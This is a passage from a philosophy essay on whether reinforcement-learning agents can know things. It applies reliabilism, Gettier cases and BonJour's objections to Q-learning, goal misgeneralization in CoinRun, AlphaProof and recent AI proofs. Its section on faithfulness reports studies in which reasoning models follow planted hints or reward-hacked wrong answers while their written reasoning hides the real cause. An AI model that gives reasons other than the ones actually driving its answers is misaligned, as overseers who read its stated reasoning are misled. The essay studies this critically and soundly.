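*Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (Zhang, 2025) proves a version of the convergence theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. But the theorem is about the limit of training, while Goldman's theory is about beliefs that someone actually holds. An agent could have badly wrong values for its first billion steps and still converge. Training always stops after finitely many steps, and the theorem gives no bound on the error at that point.

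Step sizes that meet the conditions can even give less accurate estimates in a short run. If the corridor agent used step sizes of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, its entry for going right from A would be 0.81 after ten episodes, because it would still average in the first estimate of 0. With a fixed step size of 0.5, which breaks the third condition, the entry would be 0.89, much closer to the correct 0.9. The fixed step size does better here because nothing in this corridor is random.

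Q-learning can take a very long time to converge on harder problems. Even-Dar and Mansour (2003), in *Learning Rates for Q-learning*, proved that with step sizes of 1/t, convergence time can grow exponentially with 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when the discount factor γ is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. Step sizes that shrink more slowly avoid this exponential growth. Bonnerjee, Lou and Wu, in *Sharp asymptotic theory for Q-learning with LD2Z learning rate and its generalization*, still say that the usual choices lead either to persistent bias or to impractically slow convergence.

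A reliabilist needs a result about finite training, and there are some. Li, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?*, worked out how many samples Q-learning needs to bring its error down to ε in a problem with |S| states and |A| actions. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the number is

|S||A| / ((1 − γ)⁴ε²)

In the corridor, the correct values in cell B are 1 for going right and 0.81 for going left, so errors of up to 0.09 would still leave the entries in the right order. With four entries and a discount of 0.9, the formula gives about 5 million samples. That figure is high enough to cover the hardest problems of the same size, and the corridor needs far fewer. With a discount of 0.99, the formula would give a figure 10,000 times larger.

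These results apply to agents that store their value estimates in a table. Most modern agents use a neural network instead, and the guarantees are weaker even when each estimate is just a weighted sum of features. For that simpler case, Liu, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L2*, proved how quickly the weights reach a bounded set. The weights therefore don't grow without limit, but the resulting estimates can still be wrong. The case for calling a large agent reliable has to come mostly from tests that someone has chosen.

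### Reliable over which situations?

Earl Conee and Richard Feldman pressed an objection to reliabilism called the generality problem. Suppose Smith looks out of her window on a sunny afternoon and comes to believe there is a maple tree near her house. We can describe the process that produced her belief as perception, vision, vision in good light, or vision on a Tuesday. Each description covers a different set of beliefs, and the proportion of true beliefs differs from set to set. Without a way to choose between the descriptions, a reliabilist can't say how reliable the process was.

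How reliable the corridor agent's training was depends on how we describe it. Reinforcement learning often fails, but Q-learning with a step size of 0.5 in a short corridor where nothing is random rarely fails if the agent explores. Both descriptions fit the agent's training. The narrowest description includes the starting table and every move the agent made. That process has only one possible result, so it would count as perfectly reliable whenever the belief was true, and requiring justification would add nothing to requiring truth. Demin and Frolov (2022), in *Machines and Human Epistemology*, think the problem is especially serious for machines, because they regard reliability as the only condition for knowledge that machines can meet without a generous reading of "belief".

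One reply is to let ordinary people decide how to describe the way a belief was formed. In an experiment by Martin Jönsson, people who watched clips of characters reaching conclusions largely agreed on how to describe what the characters had done. This may work for Smith, since most people would say that she saw the tree. But most people have no settled way of describing what a Q-learning agent does.

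Jack Lyons has a reply that suits machines better. He identifies the process with the algorithm the mind is running and the values of any parameters that affect it, such as the lighting in vision. Psychologists have to discover the algorithm in people, but an RL agent's programmers have already written it down, along with the step size and the discount factor.

Even a complete description of the algorithm does not determine the situations in which to test its reliability. Reliability is the proportion of a process's resulting beliefs that are true over some range of situations, and *Reliabilism and its Rivals* (Beddor 2026) discusses several ways to choose that range. It might include situations close to the believer's actual one, or situations in which conditions are normal for the process. In RL, the choice matters whenever an agent leaves its training environment.

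In a well-known example, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to play the video game CoinRun. The player starts on the left, avoids obstacles and enemies, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin, which in training was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still got past the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They had learned to go right, which had always led to the coin in training. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization.

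Suppose that such an agent meets a test level in which the coin happens to be at the right-hand end. If it believes that going right to the end leads to reward, its belief is true. The belief is justified if we measure its reliability over levels like those in training, where it is almost always true, but not if we measure it over levels with the coin in a random place, where it is usually false. The agent, the belief and the test level are the same in both cases. Appealing to normal conditions doesn't obviously help, because what counts as normal depends on whether the designers wanted an agent for levels of the original kind or one that would collect coins anywhere.

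It can also be hard to tell what the agent has learned. Langosco and colleagues needed further tests to establish that the agents were moving right rather than heading for the wall behind the coin. They also found that the part of the network that chooses actions and the part that estimates values had learned different substitutes for the coin. In a maze experiment, they rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line and then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, although nothing in training had favoured colour over shape.

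In the CoinRun experiments, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find it anywhere. More varied training makes the agent reliable over both the narrow range of situations and the wide one, so it matters less which range a reliabilist uses, though these results don't settle which one is right.

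Engineers can't cover every situation, though. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) traces the problem to training that maximizes average reward. If situations that distinguish the right goal from a substitute are rare, an agent with the wrong goal does nearly as well on average. The paper instead trains agents to minimize regret, the gap between their reward and the best possible reward, in the situations where that gap is largest. These agents were less likely to learn the wrong goal, but some still did. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies agents that train on one goal and then another, because modern AI systems go through several stages of training. According to the paper, researchers still need a theory for predicting an agent's behaviour in new situations from its training history.

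### Right by luck

Even a belief that comes from a reliable process can be true by luck. Suppose a company wants a robot to find its charging dock, which stands at the left end of a corridor. An engineer builds a simulator to train the robot's controller, but a bug puts the simulated dock at the right end. The controller trains for thousands of episodes and learns to go right. The engineer then switches off the learning and loads the trained controller into the robot. But a cleaner happened to move the real dock to the right end the night before, so the robot goes right and finds it.

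If the agent believes that going right leads to the dock, its belief is true. Training in a simulator usually gives correct results, at least with competent engineers, so a reliabilist can say that the belief is justified. But the belief is true only because the cleaner's action happened to match the engineer's mistake, which makes it a Gettier case. Like Smith, who was right because of the coins in his own pocket when his evidence was about Jones's, the agent is right because of a dock that played no part in its training.

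A critic could describe the process more narrowly, as training in this particular faulty simulator. That process doesn't reliably produce true beliefs about real corridors, so the agent's belief would be unjustified and this would not be a Gettier case. The agent lacks knowledge under either description, but the description determines which condition for knowledge it fails to meet.

Reliabilists generally accept that they need a further condition to deal with luck. Olsson, in *A Naturalistic Approach to the Generality Problem*, defines knowledge as a true belief from a reliable process that also meets "an appropriate anti-Gettier condition". One candidate is Robert Nozick's sensitivity condition, which requires that the believer, using the same method, would not have held the belief if it had been false. The robot fails this test because it would have gone right even if the dock had still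 been on the left. Another is safety, which requires that the belief be true in all the most similar situations in which the believer forms it in the same way. The robot fails this test too, because the cleaner could easily have left the dock alone.

An agent that kept learning would gradually stop depending on this kind of luck. If its first trip had ended at an empty right-hand end, Q(B, right) would have fallen from 1 to 0.5, and further failures would have lowered it more. Occasional random moves would eventually have taken the robot to the dock on the left. After enough trips in the real corridor, the agent's estimates would depend on where the real dock is. The frozen agent's estimates do not depend on the real dock's location, however many times the agent finds the dock.

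In another of Goldman's examples, from 1976, the bad luck is in the surroundings. Henry is driving through the country and clearly sees a real barn, but he doesn't realize that the area is full of façades that look just like barns from the road. Many philosophers think he doesn't know he is looking at a barn, because he could so easily have been looking at a façade. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry distinguishes global reliability, over all or many uses of a method, from local reliability, in scenarios linked to the present one. Henry's eyesight is globally but not locally reliable for identifying barns. A CoinRun agent is in much the same position when it comes across a coin at the end of a level, if most levels now have the coin somewhere else.

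### Two predictions of an elbow

Kearney and Pilarski use the barn façades to argue that accuracy alone can't justify a prediction. The predictions they discuss are general value functions, which estimate the future total of some signal. A general value function that produced random numbers would sometimes be exactly right, so accuracy at a single moment shows very little. But it isn't clear how many moments or states would be enough. A robot can't practically check every possible state, and Kearney and Pilarski argue that no fact about the world makes one smaller set the right one to check. They draw on Robert Brandom, who imagined the county of façades as part of a state full of real barns. Henry's judgements about barns are then unreliable across the county but reliable across the state, and the facts about barns don't determine which area to use.

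They also give an example with real data. A person controlled a robotic arm to handle objects, and two general value functions learned to predict the angle of its elbow. Each estimated a discounted total of the angle's future values, with a discount of 0.99, which amounts to looking about 2.5 seconds ahead. The two used the same learning method and settings, and differed only in their features, meaning how each encoded its observations before making a prediction.

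One of them predicted the movement, since its estimate rose before the elbow angle rose and fell before the angle fell. The other only tracked the angle, so its estimate changed at the same time as the angle. Yet the tracking estimate had the lower error, both from moment to moment and over the whole trial. If lower error meant better justification, the one that predicted nothing would have been the better candidate for knowledge.

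Suppose an elbow is still for 98 moments out of 100 and starts to move at the other two. If we always predict no change, we are exactly right 98 times and wrong by 1 twice, for a total error of 2. If we predict both movements but are always off by 0.05, the total error is 5. The first method has a lower average error, but it is useless at the only two moments when anyone needs a prediction.

Kearney and Pilarski take the elbow example as evidence against reliabilism, but a reliabilist can fairly reply that Goldman's theory concerns the proportion of true beliefs, and that the two systems perform differently on some beliefs. If the belief is that the elbow is about to move, the tracking system will miss every movement and the predictive one will catch most of them. The example is better evidence against using average error to measure reliability. Kearney and Pilarski's argument about the choice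 of states is harder to answer because it is a version of the generality problem.

In a sequel, *What's a good prediction?* (2020), Kearney, Koop and Pilarski showed that the mistake can spread. They put an agent in a square pen in Minecraft, where it could see 100 randomly chosen pixels and feel whether it was touching a wall. It learned to predict whether it would touch something if it reached forward. From that prediction, it then learned to predict whether it would face a wall if it turned left or right.

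The researchers compared two versions of the touch prediction, one with a rich set of features and one with a single feature that never changed. The second version could only follow what the agent had recently felt. They scored both with a measure that an agent can calculate as it learns, which estimates how close a prediction is to the best its features allow. The version with one feature scored better over 250,000 steps, presumably because its best was so poor that it was easy to reach. But predictions built on it were badly wrong. When the agent walked up to a wall and turned left, away from it, the system predicted a wall on the agent's left.

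Kearney and colleagues suggest looking at how a prediction was learned as well as at its error. Their agent adjusts a separate step size for each feature, and the step size shrinks as that feature's weight becomes stable. A large weight with a small step size therefore indicates that the prediction relies on a feature that has proved relevant. This measure separated the good touch prediction from the bad one, even though the bad one had ranked higher on the error measure.

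This is close to the requirement that a belief be based on good reasons. It concerns what the prediction depends on inside the agent and doesn't require the agent to state anything. The evidence for it is limited because the researchers tested it in one simple room where they already knew the right answers, and because they, not the agent, made the comparison.

### A believer with no idea that it is reliable

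Laurence BonJour's 1980 objection to reliabilism would apply even if we could measure reliability perfectly. BonJour imagines Norman, a completely reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence for or against clairvoyance or his having it. Norman finds himself believing, correctly, that the president is in New York. On Goldman's basic principle, the belief is justified. BonJour thought this was plainly wrong. If Norman believes that he is clairvoyant, he has no reason to believe it. If he doesn't, then from his own point of view he couldn't know where the president is, and he should treat the belief as a hunch and drop it.

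Keith Lehrer's similar example is closer to the case of a machine. A surgeon secretly implants a thermometer in a man called Truetemp, along with a device that gives him accurate thoughts about the temperature. He believes that it is exactly 74.5 degrees outside and never wonders why he believes it. The robot whose engineer loaded a finished table into it is rather like Truetemp, since someone else put the information there and the robot has no access to its source.

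Goldman replied in 1986 that Norman does have evidence against his belief. If he were clairvoyant, he would surely have noticed that his strange hunches kept turning out correct. Beddor tests this reply by imagining Norman as a baby. Baby Norman sees his mother, hears the dog and senses by clairvoyance that his father is in the kitchen. He is too young to have noticed that his clairvoyance lacks a track record. Beddor is inclined to think the baby's belief is justified, though he allows that others may disagree.

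If Beddor is right, the corridor agent has a stronger claim to justified belief than the adult Norman, because it has no background knowledge that casts doubt on its estimates. BonJour's complaint that Norman is irrational and irresponsible also assumes that Norman could have reflected and didn't, whereas the agent can't reflect. But these are odd grounds for calling a belief justified, and someone who sympathizes with BonJour could say that a system that can't doubt its beliefs can't have justified ones.

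Lyons answers BonJour differently, because he thinks a belief not based on other beliefs is justified only if it comes from a system that developed through a combination of learning and innate constraints. Eyesight meets this condition, but Truetemp's implant doesn't. A learning agent might also meet it, if its programmed update rule counts as an innate constraint. A new table into which someone had typed the numbers 0.45 and 0.875 would not meet it. Lyons's condition is about minds, so applying it to a table extends it beyond its intended use, but it gives a reliabilist a reason to treat the learned table differently from the typed one even though both produce the same behaviour.

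The frozen agent is a harder case when there is evidence against its belief. Suppose the robot's dock is still at the right end, but a faulty sensor fails to report the reward on twenty trips in a row. A person in that position would no longer be justified in believing that going right led to reward. Goldman argued in 1979 that a belief loses its justification if the believer has another reliable process available that would have led her to give it up. An agent that is still learning has such a process in its update rule. The frozen agent doesn't, so on this account its belief stays justified because it can't respond to the evidence, which seems backwards. Beddor gives other counterexamples to Goldman's account, and reliabilists have not agreed on a replacement.

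### Agents that estimate their own confidence

BonJour's objection has less force against an agent that has some indication of how far to trust its estimates. Sherstan, White and colleagues (2016), in *Introspective Agents*, propose that agents should learn to predict signals from their own learning in the same way that they learn to predict signals from the world. They suggest three measures of confidence in a prediction:

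- how often the agent has visited the state in question;
- how large it expects the error in the prediction to be; and
- how much the signal or the prediction varies.

One example is a robot in a grid of nine cells that predicts the colour of the wall in each direction. It can see a wall's colour only by moving into that wall, and it tends to move up and to the left. The colour of the upper wall keeps changing, while the others change little or not at all. In the upper left corner, the robot has plenty of experience of both walls. Its expected error is low for the left wall and high for the upper wall, so it can trust the first prediction but not the second. Elsewhere in the grid, the robot can tell from its low number of visits that it should not trust its predictions at all.

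If the corridor agent kept a count of visits, it could tell its untested entries from its well-tested ones. It could then explore where its confidence was low, or avoid those places if exploring was dangerous.

The corridor also shows why one measure isn't enough. On the agent's first move, from A to B, the reward and both entries were 0, so the error was 0 even though the estimate was wrong by 0.9. The update rule compares one of the agent's estimates with another, and here they agreed because both were wrong. A count of visits would have shown that the estimate wasn't yet reliable. Sherstan and colleagues also start the expected error high, so that one small error doesn't make the agent confident.

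Jonathan Vogel's example of Roxanne, who has no independent reason to trust her petrol gauge, raises a similar problem. She reads "full", concludes that the tank is full, and notes that the gauge was right. After many such readings, she infers that the gauge is reliable. A reliabilist seems bound to accept each step, but Roxanne has only checked the gauge against itself. An agent that judges its estimates by its own estimates risks doing the same. It is better off than Roxanne to the extent that its calculation includes real rewards, which can show that an estimate is wrong.

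Rewards can correct an agent only about the environment they come from. The robot trained in the faulty simulator could have scored well on all three measures of confidence. By the end of training, it would have visited every cell thousands of times, with almost no error and no variation. It would have been highly confident about the dock, but still right only because of the cleaner.

### Sosa's two kinds of knowledge

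Ernest Sosa's distinction between animal and reflective knowledge makes it possible to accept part of both Goldman's view and BonJour's. Sosa compares a belief to an archer's shot, which he calls apt if it hits the target because it was skilful. Suppose that a gust of wind blows a skilful shot off course and a second gust blows it back. The shot hits the target, but it isn't apt, because it succeeded through luck. Animal knowledge is apt belief, and reflective knowledge adds an apt judgement that the belief is apt.

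The robot from the simulator is much like the archer in the wind. The bug sent its training off course and the cleaner brought the result back on target, so the robot lacks even animal knowledge. If the agent that trained in the real corridor has beliefs, its belief that going right leads to reward is true because its way of learning works in corridors like this one, and that would be animal knowledge. Norman's clairvoyance could give him animal knowledge too, though BonJour could still say that he lacks reflective knowledge. Sosa says that the driver among the façades also has animal knowledge but not reflective knowledge, although many philosophers deny that the driver knows anything about the barn.

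Confidence estimates are a step towards reflective knowledge because they are predictions about how good the agent's other predictions are. To count as reflective knowledge, they would have to be right because the agent was good at assessing itself, and a visit count is a very crude form of assessment. But Sosa's account doesn't require the assessment to be in words. Its requirement is much weaker than Bringsjord and Govindarajulu's, though the plain corridor agent still doesn't meet it.

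Sosa's account still needs a criterion for when a success is due to skill. An archer's skill is the ability to hit targets in suitable conditions, such as ordinary light and wind, and an agent's skill is likewise relative to a range of environments. The CoinRun agent is very good at finding coins at the right-hand end of a level. When it comes across such a level among many others, whether it knows where the coin is depends on whether we count that ability as a skill at finding coins or as a habit of running to the right.

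## Agents trained by reinforcement learning that do state reasons

The argument against machine learning relies on the premise that a trained agent cannot state a justification. That was true of most trained systems when Bringsjord and his colleagues wrote in 2018. Since then, engineers have used RL to train some systems that write proofs and others that write out their reasoning before they answer. The premise is often false for these systems.

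### Rewards for finding proofs

AlphaProof is an agent from Google DeepMind that writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) turned proving into an RL problem in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*. The state consists of the available facts and remaining goals that Lean displays partway through a proof. An action is a tactic, a short command that moves the proof forward. For example, two tactics are enough to prove "if P and Q, then Q and P". One assumes "P and Q", and the other uses it to simplify the goal.

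The agent receives a reward of −1 for every tactic, so the shortest proof earns the highest total. It gets no bonus for being right, but correctness still matters because a proof is finished only when Lean accepts it, and the network learns from its successful attempts.

If a tactic splits a goal into parts, the position has the same value as its hardest part. If one part needs three more tactics and the other needs five, the position is worth −5, whereas adding the penalties for both parts would give −8. Hubert and colleagues chose this rule because it encourages the agent to split goals into parts of similar difficulty.

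From the tactics, Lean builds a single object that encodes the whole argument from the axioms to the conclusion, and a program called the kernel checks that it is valid. People who write Lean can mark a gap in a proof with the word "sorry" and fill it later, but AlphaProof's environment rejects any tactic that does this. The kernel doesn't check how the agent found the proof, so a lucky guess that passes is as valid as any other proof.

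The agent's neural network suggests tactics and estimates how far away a proof is. The agent uses these suggestions and estimates to search through possible continuations, as AlphaZero does in chess. The network first learned to predict text, using about 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of code and mathematics. It then learned to imitate about 300,000 steps from proofs written by people. The main RL stage came next and used many of Google's AI chips, for a total of about 80,000 chip-days.

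This stage needed far more problems than people had ever written in Lean, so a language model translated about 1 million problems into some 80 million formal statements. Some translations were unfaithful, but this didn't matter for training because AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove any statement it received.

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof trains again before it answers. It generates many variants of the problem, such as simpler or more general versions, and learns from those. Hubert and colleagues tested it on past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), leaving out geometry, and from the Putnam competition for undergraduates:

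| Computing per problem (one chip) | IMO problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 days, with training on variants | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 days, with training on variants | 58.3% | 56.1% |

At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including one that only five contestants solved. A separate system solved the geometry problem, and together they scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. Each of AlphaProof's solutions took two or three days, and experts had to translate the problems into Lean first.

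### Language models that reason in writing

RL can also train a language model to reason in ordinary prose. The Chinese company DeepSeek described a simple version in January 2025. It rewarded its model R1-Zero for correct final answers and for setting out its reasoning in the required format, but not for the individual steps. During training, the model's score on a 2024 American high-school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%, and its reasoning became much longer. OpenAI had said in 2024 that RL taught its model o1 to reason this way.

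If the reward depends on the final answer, a bad argument can earn it by ending in a correct answer. Some developers have therefore trained a second model to criticize proofs and used its assessment as the reward.

By late 2026, language models were proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, from October 26, announced results including a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how waves focus. The Chinese journalist 张 (2026) reports in *OpenAI公布数学、计算机和物理学3项新发现* that the proof covers every dimension. OpenAI's model produced it on October 18, and the Lean version was ready the next day.

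AlphaProof writes in Lean from the start, but here the prose came first. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) also describes a proof written first in prose, this one about the equations of fluid motion. About 10,000 agents, all running an unreleased model, found the proof roughly 88 hours after the first agents started. A different model, GPT-6 Astra, then spent 17 hours translating it into Lean and checking it.

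It is harder to say how much of this is due to RL. The Navier–Stokes announcement mentions that OpenAI was still training the unreleased model but doesn't mention RL. Neither does OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, which accompanied a large set of results on October 6. TechSpot connects pass-or-fail checks with RL, but only in general terms. OpenAI credited an earlier geometry result, from May, to a general-purpose reasoning model not trained specifically for mathematics. OpenAI used RL to train o1, so it probably used RL to help train these later models too. It is unclear whether Lean's verdicts ever served as their rewards, as they did in effect for AlphaProof. AlphaProof is therefore the better test of what RL can produce, even though the newer systems have proved much harder theorems.

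### The 2018 conditions applied to a prover

Bringsjord and his colleagues required a learner to understand the definition of a function (c1), produce its value for every whole number (c2) and prove that those values are correct (c3). The proof requirement used to exclude nearly every machine, but it is now the easiest of the three to check.

Take the factorial function and a program that computes it by keeping a running product. The program has two rules:

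loop(0, a) = a

loop(n + 1, a) = loop(n, (n + 1) × a)

To get 5!, we run loop(5, 1), which multiplies 1 by 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. We want to prove that loop(n, a) = a × n! for all n and a. This holds for 0, because 0! is 1. If it holds for n, then loop(n + 1, a) = (n + 1) × a × n!, which is a × (n + 1)!, so it holds for n + 1. This short proof covers infinitely many inputs. In Lean it is a textbook exercise, far easier than an Olympiad problem.

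The program meets c2 and the proof meets c3. A prover on its own does less well on c2, because it must be given a statement to prove. Four of the 2024 Olympiad problems asked for an answer as well as a proof, so the researchers had a Gemini language model suggest hundreds of candidate answers. AlphaProof quickly refuted most of the wrong ones. A language model that can write both programs and proofs doesn't need a separate model to suggest answers.

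The later standard from *Learning Ex Nihilo*, which requires a cogent, expressible and surveyable justification, fits the local smoothing conjecture better because the conjecture isn't a function with values to compute. A Lean proof is expressible and about as cogent as an argument can be, but whether it is surveyable depends on who has to survey it.

Philosophers have discussed this since 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem by having a computer check more cases than anyone could by hand. Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that nobody could survey the proof, and that mathematicians who accepted it were relying on something like an experiment. If surveying a proof means that one person reads all of it, some long Lean proofs can't be surveyed, but anyone can rerun the checker or read any step they doubt. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu also have little ground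 to object, because their own program relies on an automatic theorem prover for much of its work.

We have to judge a system's justification for each result rather than in general, because it can meet the standard for one theorem and miss it for the next. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examines OpenAI's October 6 release, for which the company gave its model about 4,000 open problems. OpenAI published results on 372 of them. Of those results, 42% came with a complete Lean proof, and the rest had only a proof in prose. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues call normal at the frontier of mathematics.

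People will continue to disagree about condition c1. Under the 2018 paper's tests, a system counts as understanding a definition if it answers questions about it and proves things from it, so some systems trained with RL have now really learned some functions in the paper's sense. Someone who agrees with Searle will say that these systems still understand nothing, but no proof could change that person's mind, because the man in the Chinese Room could produce the same proof by following rules.

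There are more ordinary reasons for doubt about AlphaProof. It works on mistranslated problems as readily as on correctly translated ones, because its task doesn't require it to notice the difference. It also works within a fixed library of concepts. Hubert and colleagues say it would need to build new theory to do research mathematics, which they treat as a problem for the future.

Human readers have also complained about a lack of understanding, mostly their own. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen describes a write-up that spends a long time on routine preparation and then introduces what he considers the crux of the proof as if it were obvious. He writes that there was a Lean proof, "but that doesn't give me any understanding". OpenAI calls its October manuscripts "raw research data" and has asked outside experts to organize groups to make sense of them. None of this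 shows that the system didn't understand its own proof. A teacher would suspect that a student who hurried past the crux hadn't understood it, but a language model may just have learned a bad style.

By the strict standard, AlphaProof could know thousands of theorems and still know nothing that RL taught it directly. When it proves a theorem, it has an argument that ends in that theorem, which is how Bringsjord and Govindarajulu want machines to learn. To find such arguments, it uses estimates, learned from reward, of which tactics are promising and how long the rest of the proof will be. If the network estimates that a goal is twelve tactics from a proof, it has no argument for that number, just as the corridor agent has none for 0.45.

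### Whether the stated reason is the real one

Ingrid had excellent evidence that a neighbourhood was dangerous, but she believed it because a black cat crossed the street. If asked, she could recite the evidence, and it would be a good argument, but it still wouldn't be why she held the belief. Most philosophers therefore think she lacks knowledge, so a machine that can state a good justification may lack knowledge too.

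On the usual account of basing, a belief is based on a reason if the reason causes or sustains the belief in the right way. Keith Lehrer objected in 1971 with the case of a lawyer whose faith in tarot cards leads him to believe that his client is innocent. The lawyer then finds a complicated but sound argument for the client's innocence. He sees that it is sound, but his faith in the cards, not the argument, keeps him convinced despite strong feelings about the crime. Lehrer thought the lawyer knows that his client is innocent. Many others think he doesn't, because he would believe it whether or not the argument was sound.

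AlphaProof satisfies the causal account. At the Olympiad, the language model guessed candidate answers, and the system accepted one only when it had a proof. If the proof had failed, the system would not have accepted that answer.

The connection is looser when the reasoning is in prose. A language model writes its reasoning before its answer, and every word can depend on the words before it, so the reasoning can affect the answer, but it doesn't have to. Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects what actually led the model to its answer. Faithfulness in this sense is close to what philosophers call basing.

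In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples in which the correct option was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions. In another test, the prompt suggested an answer, and accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points when the suggestion was wrong. The models' explanations argued for the chosen option and hardly ever mentioned the pattern or the suggestion.

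Those models had not learned to reason at length through RL. Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested two that had, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave each model the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer, or an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint was very probably the cause, so the researchers checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. Averaged over six kinds of hint, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so lack of space doesn't explain the omissions.

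They also tested whether more RL would make the model's stated reasoning more faithful. They rewarded the model for correct answers to hard problems, on the theory that it would have to use its reasoning to solve them. Faithfulness rose at first, then levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on a harder one.

In the experiment most relevant to learning from reward, the researchers planted hints that pointed to wrong answers and rewarded the models for choosing those answers. The models learned to do so on more than 99% of the questions, but in most of the setups they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. Reward had produced the habit, as it did in the corridor agent, and the reasons the models stated had little to do with it.

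A model can give an unfaithful explanation and still have a good reason for its answer. A professor's opinion is decent evidence about a question in her field, and a person who answered correctly because of it might well count as knowing the answer. If the model relied on that opinion but gave a different reason, its mistake would be in its account of how it knew. This defence doesn't apply to the experiment with wrong answers, because false answers can't be knowledge.

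Hints are also artificial, and other studies have looked for the same problem without them. Iván Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) asked models pairs of questions, such as whether one thing is larger than another and whether the second is larger than the first. Some models said yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time. The researchers found clear signs of such rationalizing in 13% of cases for GPT-4o mini, 0.37% for R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. These rates of unfaithfulness are much lower than those in the hint experiments, but they cover only one kind.

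The difference makes sense if faithfulness depends on whether the model needs its reasoning, since a model can copy an answer out of the metadata without writing several paragraphs first. Tamera Lanham and colleagues (2023) tested whether models' answers depend on their written reasoning by cutting the reasoning short or inserting a mistake into it. The answer often changed on some tasks and seldom changed on others. In 2025 Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind made tasks hard enough that models had to work through them in writing, and found that the models then had great difficulty hiding what they were doing. There is therefore good reason to think that the answer to a long calculation or a proof is based on the written steps, but much less reason to think so when a long explanation accompanies a quick judgement.

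### People who misreport their reasons

All this would count heavily against machines if people always knew why they believed things, but in 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected evidence that they often don't. In one study, shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best. The pairs were identical, but the further right a pair was, the more shoppers chose it (12%, 17%, 31% and 40%, from left to right). When the researchers asked why, nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone who was asked directly whether it had made a difference said it hadn't.

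In another study, people memorized pairs of words and then named a detergent. Those who had memorized "ocean" and "moon" were about twice as likely to name Tide. They explained that Tide was the best-known brand, that their mother used it, or that they liked the box.

Nisbett and Wilson thought that, when asked for their reasons, people draw on general ideas about what usually causes what, rather than lie. They noted that outsiders who only heard about an experiment tended to give the same explanations as the participants.

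Language models do something very similar. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimates the sum, another computes its last digit, and together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model describes the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. It apparently learned how to add separately from how people explain addition.

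This parallel is a problem for anyone who denies knowledge to every agent that misreports its reasons. A person who adds in her head by an unusual method, and then says she used the one taught in school, still knows that the answer is 95. Her mistake is about how her own mind reached it. Reliabilists can explain this easily, since the process she used is reliable whatever she says about it.

Models and people may still differ in how well they report their reasons. Researchers designed both the hint experiments, which produced the 25% figure, and the stockings study to bring out the problem, so we can't use either to estimate how often it happens in ordinary life. People also have checks that a model may lack. For example, a shopper who learned that the stockings were identical would probably stop insisting on the quality of the last pair.

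How a claim was found matters even less when there is a checked proof. Mathematicians often find a result by analogy or by playing with examples and then write a proof that leaves this out. Hans Reichenbach distinguished in 1938 between how someone discovers a claim and how she justifies it. Once a mathematician has the proof, she can rely on it, and she would withdraw the claim if someone found a gap. The same could be true of a model that first guesses a theorem and then proves it, as long as it would give up the guess if the proof failed. OpenAI published only ten summaries of the model's reasoning with its October 6 results, which makes it hard to study how the model found them but doesn't weaken the proofs.

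### Justifications that come from outside

In the Navier–Stokes case, one model found the argument and another wrote the version that Lean checked. Human staff helped with the manuscripts and Lean versions of some earlier results, presented in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. So part of the justification came from outside the system that found the answer.

Lisa Schut and colleagues went further and got usable ideas out of AlphaZero, which can't state any. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, published in a journal in 2025, they looked for patterns in the network's activations that distinguished the lines of play it chose from worse ones. They kept a pattern only if they could teach it to a weaker version of the program through example positions, and if it fit AlphaZero's games better than human games. Four leading grandmasters then tried to find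 the best moves in positions that illustrated the patterns. After studying AlphaZero's choices, all four did better on new positions.

The grandmasters saw moves and variations, with no explanation in words. If one of them later works out why a strange-looking plan is good, the explanation is hers. AlphaZero can't use it to answer a doubt or correct a mistake, even if it correctly describes what AlphaZero's internal state responds to. On Brandom's view, other people can supply a knower's entitlement to a claim, but this doesn't cover AlphaZero's moves, because a chess move isn't a claim.

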